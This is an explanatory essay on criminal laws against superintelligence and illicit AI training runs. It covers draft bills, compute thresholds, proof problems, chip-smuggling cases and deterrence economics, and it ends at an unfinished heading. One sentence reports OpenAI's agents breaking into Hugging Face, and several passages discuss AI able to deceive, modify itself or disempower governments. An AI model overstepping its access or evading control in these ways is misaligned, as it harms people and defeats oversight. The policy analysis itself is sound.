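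Between those dates, the sponsors changed their description of what they want to ban. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defined ASI as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that chatbots already on sale met this test, since they match many people at translation, programming and routine writing. The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". This is narrower, but it still leaves open whether the AI is compared with an average person or a leading specialist.

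Under both versions, ASI also includes any AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A system with that ability would be illegal even if it were bad at everything else.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This ban could matter more than the one on ASI, because a model might acquire such an ability years before anyone builds ASI. A developer might discover the ability only by testing the finished model. Whether she had then committed a crime would depend on the mental state the statute requires.

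The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A president who disliked the rules could prolong the pause by leaving the department without staff. Casar told reporters that the pause would not cover all AI. Once the rules were written, companies would have to submit a plan to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one.

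The penalties apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans and the pause. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces the company to dissolve, give up its charter and stop doing business permanently. The ban on circumvention would suit a case like Hentzau's four linked projects, but dissolving Hentzau would leave its model intact. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but unless the law also covered lesser models, creditors might sell them to a competitor along with the chips.

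The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The maximum for chemical weapons is higher, since section 229 allows a prison sentence of any length.

The bill would also make it US policy to pursue a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies, and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The bill would come before any treaty, whereas Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention after the treaty was written. With no treaty to implement, Congress would most likely have to base the bill on its power to regulate interstate commerce.

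### The British draft

Britain has a more detailed text, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg as a first step towards an international agreement, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons in September 2026 as a private member's bill, which is one proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

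ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines ASI by the harm it could do. An AI system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would not have to decide how many human abilities a system must exceed, but it would have to predict the outcome of a conflict that has not happened, which expert witnesses could dispute at length.

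ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to develop ASI intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk. Intentional development includes work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill", such as breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction, manipulating people, obtaining money or developing dangerous technology. A security company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks could come close to this offence, and the draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence. This prevents developers from escaping liability by claiming a peaceful purpose, but it could also expose companies whose purpose really is peaceful to prosecution.

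To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show that the risk was substantial and that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have taken it. If the work did materially improve a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. The court also presumes that a developer was reckless if they ignored the government's prescribed precautions, that failure was connected with the risk, and there is no evidence to the contrary.

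A separate offence covers the automation of AI research, and it could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. It applies when AI systems do a substantial part of the research and influence its aims or methods, unless a person has approved those aims and methods before each important stage. A laboratory could let AI agents run experiments overnight if a scientist had approved the plan. If the agents chose the next experiment themselves, the staff who set up the system could face the same maximum penalty as people who built a superintelligence.

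That maximum is life in prison. A company can be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, this comes to £2 billion plus up to about £2.7 million a day. The court must also order the forfeiture of the trained model, the code, the data, the hardware and every copy, and then have them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence.

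Even junior employees could be convicted under the draft, which treats anyone who participates in activities that contribute to a company's offence as having committed it too. To escape conviction, the employee must show that he did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. In Ruritania, Anna Tarl would have been at risk because she had worked on the third project and could no longer claim ignorance after she recognised the model. The draft would give immunity to people who report in good faith, but it leaves the details to later regulations. When sentencing, judges would have to consider how much control an offender had, so a junior engineer could expect a lighter sentence than a director.

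Section 20 of the draft cites the wrong subsection. It sets the penalty for an offence "under section 13(7)", but that subsection covers the government's reviews of its own risk assessment. The offence, failing to take prescribed precautions, is in section 13(9). Parliament could easily correct this, but if it did not, a defence lawyer could argue that the draft creates an offence without a penalty.

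### Earlier proposals

American proposals included prison terms before the campaigns against superintelligence began to produce bills. In early 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI delivered an action plan commissioned by the US State Department. The plan recommended that Congress outlaw training runs above a compute threshold, and that the authorities consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail for violators. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. A few weeks later, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model legislation that would have required federal permits for the most powerful systems and made some violations crimes.

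ControlAI's October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed to prevent ASI for 20 years through national bans, licences and a treaty. The group's British draft turns part of that plan into criminal offences.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have cut ties between American and Chinese AI by banning trade in the technology and joint research. Trade violations would have carried the penalties of export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach. The Sanders-Casar bill has the same maximum sentence, but the offence in Hawley's bill did not depend on how dangerous a model was. The bill would not have limited the size of models trained in the United States, but someone could have gone to prison for sending even a weak one to China.

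The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would enforce its rules with fines. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. That is 100 times MIRI's Strict Threshold. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme before deploying such a system. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for deploying without complying at no less than $1 million a day. Since the fine depends on deployment, a company that trained a powerful model and used it only in secret might never have to pay.

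### What enacted laws do instead

The AI laws that governments have passed punish companies with fines, mostly for failing to manage or disclose risks. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider may still train such a model but must assess and reduce the risks.

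California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also chosen civil penalties. Under these state laws, a developer that follows the safety and reporting rules can train a model of any size.

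| Proposal or law | Act punished | Who is liable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, unapproved runs above 10²² FLOP, unmonitored chips, restricted research | Left to each state | Left to each state, but must deter |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Developing or deploying ASI, breaking or evading the pause | People and companies | Up to 20 years; dissolution |
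| ControlAI's British draft (2026) | Developing or deploying ASI, automating AI research | People and companies | Up to life; up to £18 million or 10% of turnover |
| Hawley's China bill (2025) | Trading AI technology with China | People and companies | Up to 20 years |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Deploying a model above 10²⁶ operations without complying with federal testing | Whoever deploys it | At least $1 million a day |
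| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Breaking safety and reporting rules | Large developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Breaking safety and reporting rules | Large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. One violation in California would cost at most $1 million, which the company takes in every 26 minutes. A fine that size may be enough to make it file a report on time, but is very unlikely to stop a training run that the directors expect to earn billions.

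### The case for punishment

Supporters of a criminal ban argue that the companies have admitted the danger and carried on anyway. In the sponsors' announcement, Sanders cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, his office also said that AI companies had promised to pause if their systems became too hard to control, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Casar objects to letting each company decide based on its own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry is allowed to do.

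Scher and colleagues describe the race between companies as a collective action problem. A director may think ASI is dangerous but see no point in stopping if she expects a competitor to build it anyway. A criminal law that applied to every company would remove much of that excuse, provided directors believed prosecutors would enforce it against their competitors too.

A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer, Swante Scholz, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Endorsements from people who chose to sign are weak evidence of what most staff think, but they suggest that a prosecutor investigating a violation might find willing witnesses.

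### The objections

The argument for long sentences depends heavily on how dangerous ASI would be. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will see little reason to imprison a researcher. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think a race to build ASI would be worse.

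Even people who worry about superintelligence may reject these bills. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government does not consider it the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November 2026, but the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

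The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Congress with a Republican majority, according to the Los Angeles Times article. President Trump regards AI as a race with China that the United States must win. In a speech to the United Nations that September, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

As Trump's view suggests, other countries may carry on despite any national ban. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. MIRI's own estimate partly supports them. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

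These estimates are rough, but they show why a national law alone would gain little time. ControlAI accepts this, and its founder, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an American ban must come with an international policy to stop ASI everywhere, including in China. The objection is therefore much stronger against a national ban alone than against a treaty enforced by national laws.

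A company could also move its own work abroad. The British draft punishes only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, though it defines them broadly. If engineers in London controlled a training run on rented chips in Norway, a court could find that a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. If the company sent the engineers to Norway too and directed the project from there, the law would not cover them, even if they were all British.

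Parliament could close this gap by applying the law to British nationals and companies abroad, as it did in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The company might respond by hiring foreign engineers through a foreign subsidiary. It would then be very hard for Britain to prosecute the people who ran the project, and only the country where they worked could do so easily.

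## How would a court define and prove an illicit training run?

Prosecutors in any country will have to show that the accused did something the law forbids, with the state of mind the law requires. "Illicit training run" is too vague for an indictment because it doesn't specify what makes a run illicit, so legislators have to define the forbidden act. The proposals so far contain four candidates: exceeding a compute threshold, developing a model with a forbidden capability, holding unregistered chips, and doing banned research. Which act legislators choose determines what evidence prosecutors need and how early the police can intervene.

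Legislators also have to choose which state of mind the crime requires. Many American criminal codes draw on the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. If Ruritania punishes only people who knowingly exceed the cap, prosecutors must show that Hentzau's research director knew the four projects formed one run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a recklessness standard, they would only have to show that he saw a serious risk of this and went ahead anyway.

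Refusing to look at the totals would not protect him in an American court. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. His lawyers' advice that each project counted separately might help him more. A mistake about the criminal law is ordinarily no excuse, but some statutes punish only those who act "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Court held that this required the defendant to know his conduct was unlawful. A director who sincerely believed his lawyers might not have acted willfully in that sense.

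### Counting the operations

A compute threshold is the easiest of the four for a court to apply, because the prosecution can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the running time. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the software can skip half of the multiplications.) Chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so 40 percent of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. That gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip.

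A thousand H100s together perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which MIRI's draft agreement bans a run outright, in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same calculation gives these times for other numbers of chips:

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 200 | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
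| 20,000 | 21 minutes | 35 hours |

The 40 percent figure is the weak point. A company that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days breaks the law at 40 percent of their rated speed (1.04 × 10²⁴ operations) but not at 38 percent (9.8 × 10²³). The jury would have to choose between two experts whose estimates differ by two percentage points, and the prosecution must prove its figure beyond a reasonable doubt.

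The experts might also count different things. A common shortcut multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of pieces of text it learned from, then by six. This leaves out operations that the chips repeated after a crash or to save memory, so the total is usually lower than the one the hardware records. The experts might also disagree about number formats, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A statute that specifies only "10²⁴ operations" leaves the judge to resolve these disputes. Outside estimates would not settle them either, since Scher and colleagues note that, for lack of public data, only some well-known models have confident estimates of their training compute.

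Congress could make the offence easier to prove by limiting chip-hours instead of operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours, so the law might forbid anyone to use more than 700,000 H100-hours on one model. Prosecutors would then need to prove only the number of chips and how long they ran. This would be somewhat unfair to badly organised companies, which would reach the limit after fewer useful operations than efficient ones. Congress could not keep the FLOP limit and order jurors to presume 40 percent utilisation, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not make a jury presume part of the offence and leave the accused to disprove it.

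A lower threshold for approval, such as MIRI's 10²² FLOP, makes most of these disputes unimportant. If a company trained in secret and its experts argued that the total was just under 10²⁴ FLOP, they would be admitting to a run almost a hundred times the size allowed without approval. Hentzau's run is also too far over the Ruritanian cap for small corrections to the estimate to matter. To bring 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP down to the cap, its experts would have to show that the chips ran at 13 percent of their rated speed instead of 40.

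Hentzau's better defence is that it conducted four runs. A statute can answer this by counting all the computation that contributed to the final model, including the computation used to make any model it started from. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act similarly counts the computation used in activities meant to improve a model before release, such as the main training, the production of artificial training data, and later adjustments.

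An overly broad rule would cover people who did very little of the training themselves. Someone who downloads a large public model and adapts it on one chip has produced a model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train, though she supplied almost none of that computation. To avoid this, the statute could count only computation by the accused and people who acted with them. It could also exempt models that existed before the law took effect.

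A separate offence could punish people who split a training run to avoid the limit. American banking law has had a similar offence since 1986, when Congress made it a crime to split up cash transactions so that a bank would not have to report them. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had split payments on a $160,000 casino debt to keep each below the $10,000 reporting level. It did so because the statute said "willfully" and the jury had not been required to find that he knew splitting was illegal. Within the year, Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge. An AI statute could start from the amended version and require only an intent to avoid the limit.

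Even a perfectly drafted threshold would miss some dangerous work, because a developer can also improve a model's answers by finding better algorithms or by giving the model more computation each time someone uses it. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that future agreements may have to cover the main training, the adjustments made after it, and the computation used when the model is run.

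### Holding unregistered chips

The model already exists by the time investigators have counted 10²⁴ operations. A run on 1,000 hidden chips would reach that total in 29 days, which leaves police very little time to find the building, get a warrant and stop it. If holding the chips is itself a crime, officers can seize them before the run starts.

According to the table, a 16-chip limit like MIRI's would prevent hidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but not of 10²². A single H100 would reach 10²² FLOP in 289 days, so a limit on possession could prevent runs of that size only by forbidding people to own even one chip. For smaller runs, the law would still need an offence based on the computation itself.

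The arithmetic is also a reason for penalties to rise with the number of chips. A laboratory that forgets to register its seventeenth H100 has broken the limit, but would still need more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Drug laws already punish large quantities more heavily than small ones. The regulator would also have to maintain a public list of how many H100s each chip is equivalent to, or owners could not tell whether they were within the law. Nvidia's newer B200, for example, performs more than twice as many operations per second as the H100, so about seven of them would reach a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

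Two Supreme Court cases about weapons suggest what mental element American courts would require. *United States v. Freed* (1971) held that a man with unregistered hand grenades could be guilty even if he did not know that they were unregistered. *Staples v. United States* (1994) held that a man with an unregistered machine gun could be guilty only if he knew that his rifle could fire automatically. The Court reasoned that people expect grenades to be regulated, whereas many Americans innocently own rifles. AI chips are legal goods with ordinary uses, so a court would probably follow *Staples* and require proof that the owner knew how many chips he had and what kind they were.

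A possession offence doesn't cover registered chips. A company with 100,000 of them in a licensed data centre could break the training cap in a few hours and still hold every chip lawfully. The offence works against hidden projects, but restraining large, known companies requires the cap itself.

### Dangerous capabilities and the vagueness objection

A ban on dangerous capabilities would target what the drafters fear most directly. It would cover an efficient method that produced a superintelligence with 10²³ FLOP, which a compute threshold would miss, and would exempt a huge model that could only forecast the weather. But a court would need a reliable way to test what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as at an early stage, and warn that many important properties may remain hard to verify. It would be even harder to prove that the developer knew,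 before the run ended, that the model would have a banned capability.

The legal objection is that such a definition is too vague to justify sending anyone to prison. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and judges use this clause to strike down vague criminal laws. Under *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), a criminal law must be clear enough that ordinary people can understand what it prohibits and that police and prosecutors cannot apply it to whomever they please. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people must similarly be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them criminally liable.

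This objection applies easily to Sanders and Casar's first definition, which refers to a broad range of tasks without saying how many. The definition also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify, which would make a developer's guilt depend on what other people might do with her model.

The sponsors' other definition, AI with the ability to disempower humanity, is open to a different objection, that it is too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as vague a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A jury deciding whether a model could overthrow the government would also have to imagine events that never took place. The comparison is imperfect, because the jury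 would be judging a real model, and the Court said it did not doubt that most laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did are constitutional.

Defenders of a capability ban can reply that criminal law often depends on matters of degree. American businessmen have gone to prison for unreasonable restraint of trade, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the offence was too vague. Their better reply is that the regulator can settle the doubt before anyone commits a crime. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court was more tolerant of vague rules for businesses, partly because a business can ask the authorities what a rule means. A statute could require companies to submit large models for testing, let the regulator decide which ones the ban covers, and punish anyone who carries on after being told that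 a model is banned. The jury would only have to decide whether the company disobeyed.

Congress already lets officials fill in the details of some crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances, which makes manufacturing it a crime. A similar arrangement for AI would not cover a developer who hides a model, because officials would never make a decision about it. The statute therefore also needs a simpler offence of failing to submit a model for testing, and the simplest way to define which models developers must submit is a compute threshold.

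### Research bans and free speech

A ban on research, meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the cap, has a worse vagueness problem. "Research that advances AI towards superintelligence" might include work on chip design or statistics, and scientists often learn what a result is useful for only after they have it. In the United States, the ban would also face a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment protects scientific writing as well as political speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance.

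The nearest precedent for such an order is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if the person who has it never saw a secret document. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction blocking publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war.

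The injunction lasted about six months. Other people worked out similar information, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing it. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* then published the article. Supporters of a research ban can cite Warren's reasoning, but a preliminary order from one trial judge does not bind other courts. The outcome suggests that such orders have little practical value once several people are close to the same discovery, as is often true in AI.

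The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI in subject. American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so a researcher needed a licence to put the code on the internet, where foreigners could read it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and an appeal panel agreed in 1999. The appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

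In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may have more room to regulate code because of what code does. Phil Karn, an engineer, challenged the same export rules and lost in the trial court. Officials had let him export a book with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. An AI statute that allowed a training method on paper but banned it as software would be as easy to ridicule and would stop very little.

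The most promising reply to the free-speech objection is to punish experiments but not publication. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card in protest, the government may restrict conduct that carries a message if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts no more than it needs to. Using a cluster of chips to test a new training method looks more like conduct than speech. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments, and a judge might conclude that the ban's real purpose was to stop people from learning something.

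Congress could also ban helping an illicit project. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving listed terrorist groups any training or expert advice, even on peaceful subjects, but stressed that people could still say what they liked independently. A similar law could make it a crime for a scientist to design an algorithm for Hentzau's secret run, but not to publish the same algorithm in a journal. Such a law would probably survive in court, but it wouldn't stop publication, which is how most algorithms have spread.

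### What prosecutors prove in chip-smuggling cases

No court has tried anyone for an illicit training run, but American prosecutors have recently brought a series of cases over smuggled AI chips. Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a US licence, and anyone who willfully violates this rule, or conspires to, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by the time it announced an investigation of the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

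The first conviction, according to the prosecutor at a news conference covered by KEDT (2025), was of Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The evidence included false shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, which Hao Global could not easily explain because it had almost no assets. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

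Export records were a large part of the case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles. ALX had sent more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the supposed buyers never paid for the goods. The money came from Hong Kong and China, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The Commerce Department could confirm from its own files that ALX had no export licence. Willfulness was harder to prove, and the evidence for it was messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to avoid American law.

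A Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). In June, in what was probably the same case, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for such a conspiracy (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The maximum sentence under the export statute is 20 years.

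In the largest case, prosecutors say about $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China through Southeast Asia. The servers are widely believed to be made by the California company Super Micro. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, he helped set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection after the real ones had left for China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reported that surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

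Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty and had a trial date of 2 November 2026, and a third defendant is a fugitive. In mid-November the allegations had still not been proven in court, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The company is not a defendant.

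Prosecutors have also charged people whose purchases fell through. Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English allegedly tried to buy controlled chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026). Both deals that the Justice Department describes, including one for 500 servers, failed. The charge is conspiracy, which rests on the agreement, and the evidence includes their text messages and a certificate in which English named a Thai company as the final user. Prosecutors could likewise charge directors with conspiracy if they had approved an illegal run but not yet started it.

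These cases support an offence based on chips more than one based on computation. To convict a smuggler, the government must show where the chips went, that nobody had a licence, and that the defendant knew the shipment was illegal. Invoices, bank records and messages can prove all three. The indictment of Greg Lui, a California computer dealer, cites a packing list for 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur and an email in which an alleged accomplice said all 27 had gone on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). No prosecutor in these cases had to show what the chips computed. Hsu and Sun also pleaded guilty, so no defence expert tested the evidence against them before a jury.

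### Proving what the chips did

To prove an illicit training run, prosecutors would have to reconstruct the computation. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do and shows that too little time is left over for a violation. An inspector could check the register by rerunning some of the listed jobs and comparing the results.

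The register would have to be very complete. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 8 percent of them, so the operator can rule one out by accounting for a little more than 92 percent of the chip-hours. An unapproved run of 10²² FLOP would take less than a tenth of one percent of them. In a larger data centre, both runs would be harder to spot among the other jobs.

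A gap in the register may justify further inspection under the treaty, but it is not enough to convict someone of an illicit training run, because the chips may have been idle or the records carelessly kept. A statute can avoid this problem by making it an offence to run a large data centre without a complete register. American companies cannot withhold documents on grounds of self-incrimination, and under *Braswell v. United States* (1988) neither can an employee who keeps the company's records.

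New technical methods might not be admissible at first. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence considers whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. A government that wanted to use a new method at trial would have to publish its error rate well in advance. Scher and Thiergart discuss identifying a chip's task from its power consumption, for example, but expect this to be difficult if the operator is trying to hide the task. They say most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but their estimates assume that the violator is a well-funded state, so the methods may work sooner against an ordinary company.

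Secret evidence is another problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to help find hidden chips with methods such as analyzing supply-chain data and measuring power use. An agency may refuse to explain in open court how it found the building where the chips are kept. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace secret documents with summaries, but only if the accused can still defend himself about as well as he could with the originals. Prosecutors would usually do better to use the secret information as a lead, search the building, and base the case on what they find there.

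They would also need someone to explain the records. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. In Ruritania, the logs might show only that four jobs ran on the same chips, but Anna Tarl could connect the projects by testifying that the third began with the model from the second. Any messages in which the director discussed splitting the projects would be strong evidence of what he knew.

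## Who should be punished, and how severely?

Once prosecutors can show that Hentzau AI broke the cap, Ruritania's courts need a rule for deciding whom to punish. Hundreds of people may have contributed to the run, from the engineers who loaded the data to the investors who paid for the chips, but few of them could have stopped the research director. Parliament also has to set the penalty in advance, and make it severe enough that the people who decide whether to break the cap would rather obey it.

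### Probability, penalty and gain

Economists usually approach this through an essay that Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence, p the chance of conviction, and f the penalty converted into money. The offence is then worth

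p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values a given sum. The first term covers the case in which a court convicts him and he pays the penalty out of his gain, and the second the case in which he gets away with it. For someone who cares only about the average result, the whole expression comes to Y − pf. The threat deters him if pf is greater than Y, so the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of punishment.

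Suppose Hentzau expects to gain $2 billion from its model and faces a 20 percent chance of punishment. The penalty then has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. If the court confiscates the $2 billion, that counts towards the penalty, so the fine has to exceed $8 billion.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to outweigh a $2 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $40 billion |
| 20% | More than $10 billion |
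| 50% | More than $4 billion |
| 80% | More than $2.5 billion |

Hentzau may not have $10 billion. If everything it could sell would raise $6 billion, a larger fine would cost its owners no more than a $6 billion one. With a 20 percent chance of punishment, their expected loss would be only $1.2 billion, so no fine could deter the company. If inspectors raised the chance of punishment above one in three, a $6 billion fine would be enough.

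In this simple version, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts believed the chance mattered more. Two studies from the 1960s that compared seven serious crimes across American states mostly supported this belief. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin also concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the length of the sentence.

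Most of this evidence concerns crimes such as burglary and robbery, and a board of directors with legal advice may pay closer attention to a statutory maximum than a burglar does. But Becker's model implies that certainty matters more than severity for people who enjoy risk, as the founders of AI companies may. Research on corporate crime is thinner. A 2014 review by Sally Simpson and colleagues found the evidence on most single measures inconclusive, with better results for combinations such as inspections and penalties together.

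Legislators still have a reason to prefer severity, because writing a longer sentence into a bill costs nothing, while raising the chance of conviction requires paying for inspectors, prosecutors and judges. But Becker pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict if they think the penalty is too harsh. An AI treaty that relied on a severe but unlikely punishment would run into this problem when a defendant was sympathetic.

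### Prison, licences and dissolution

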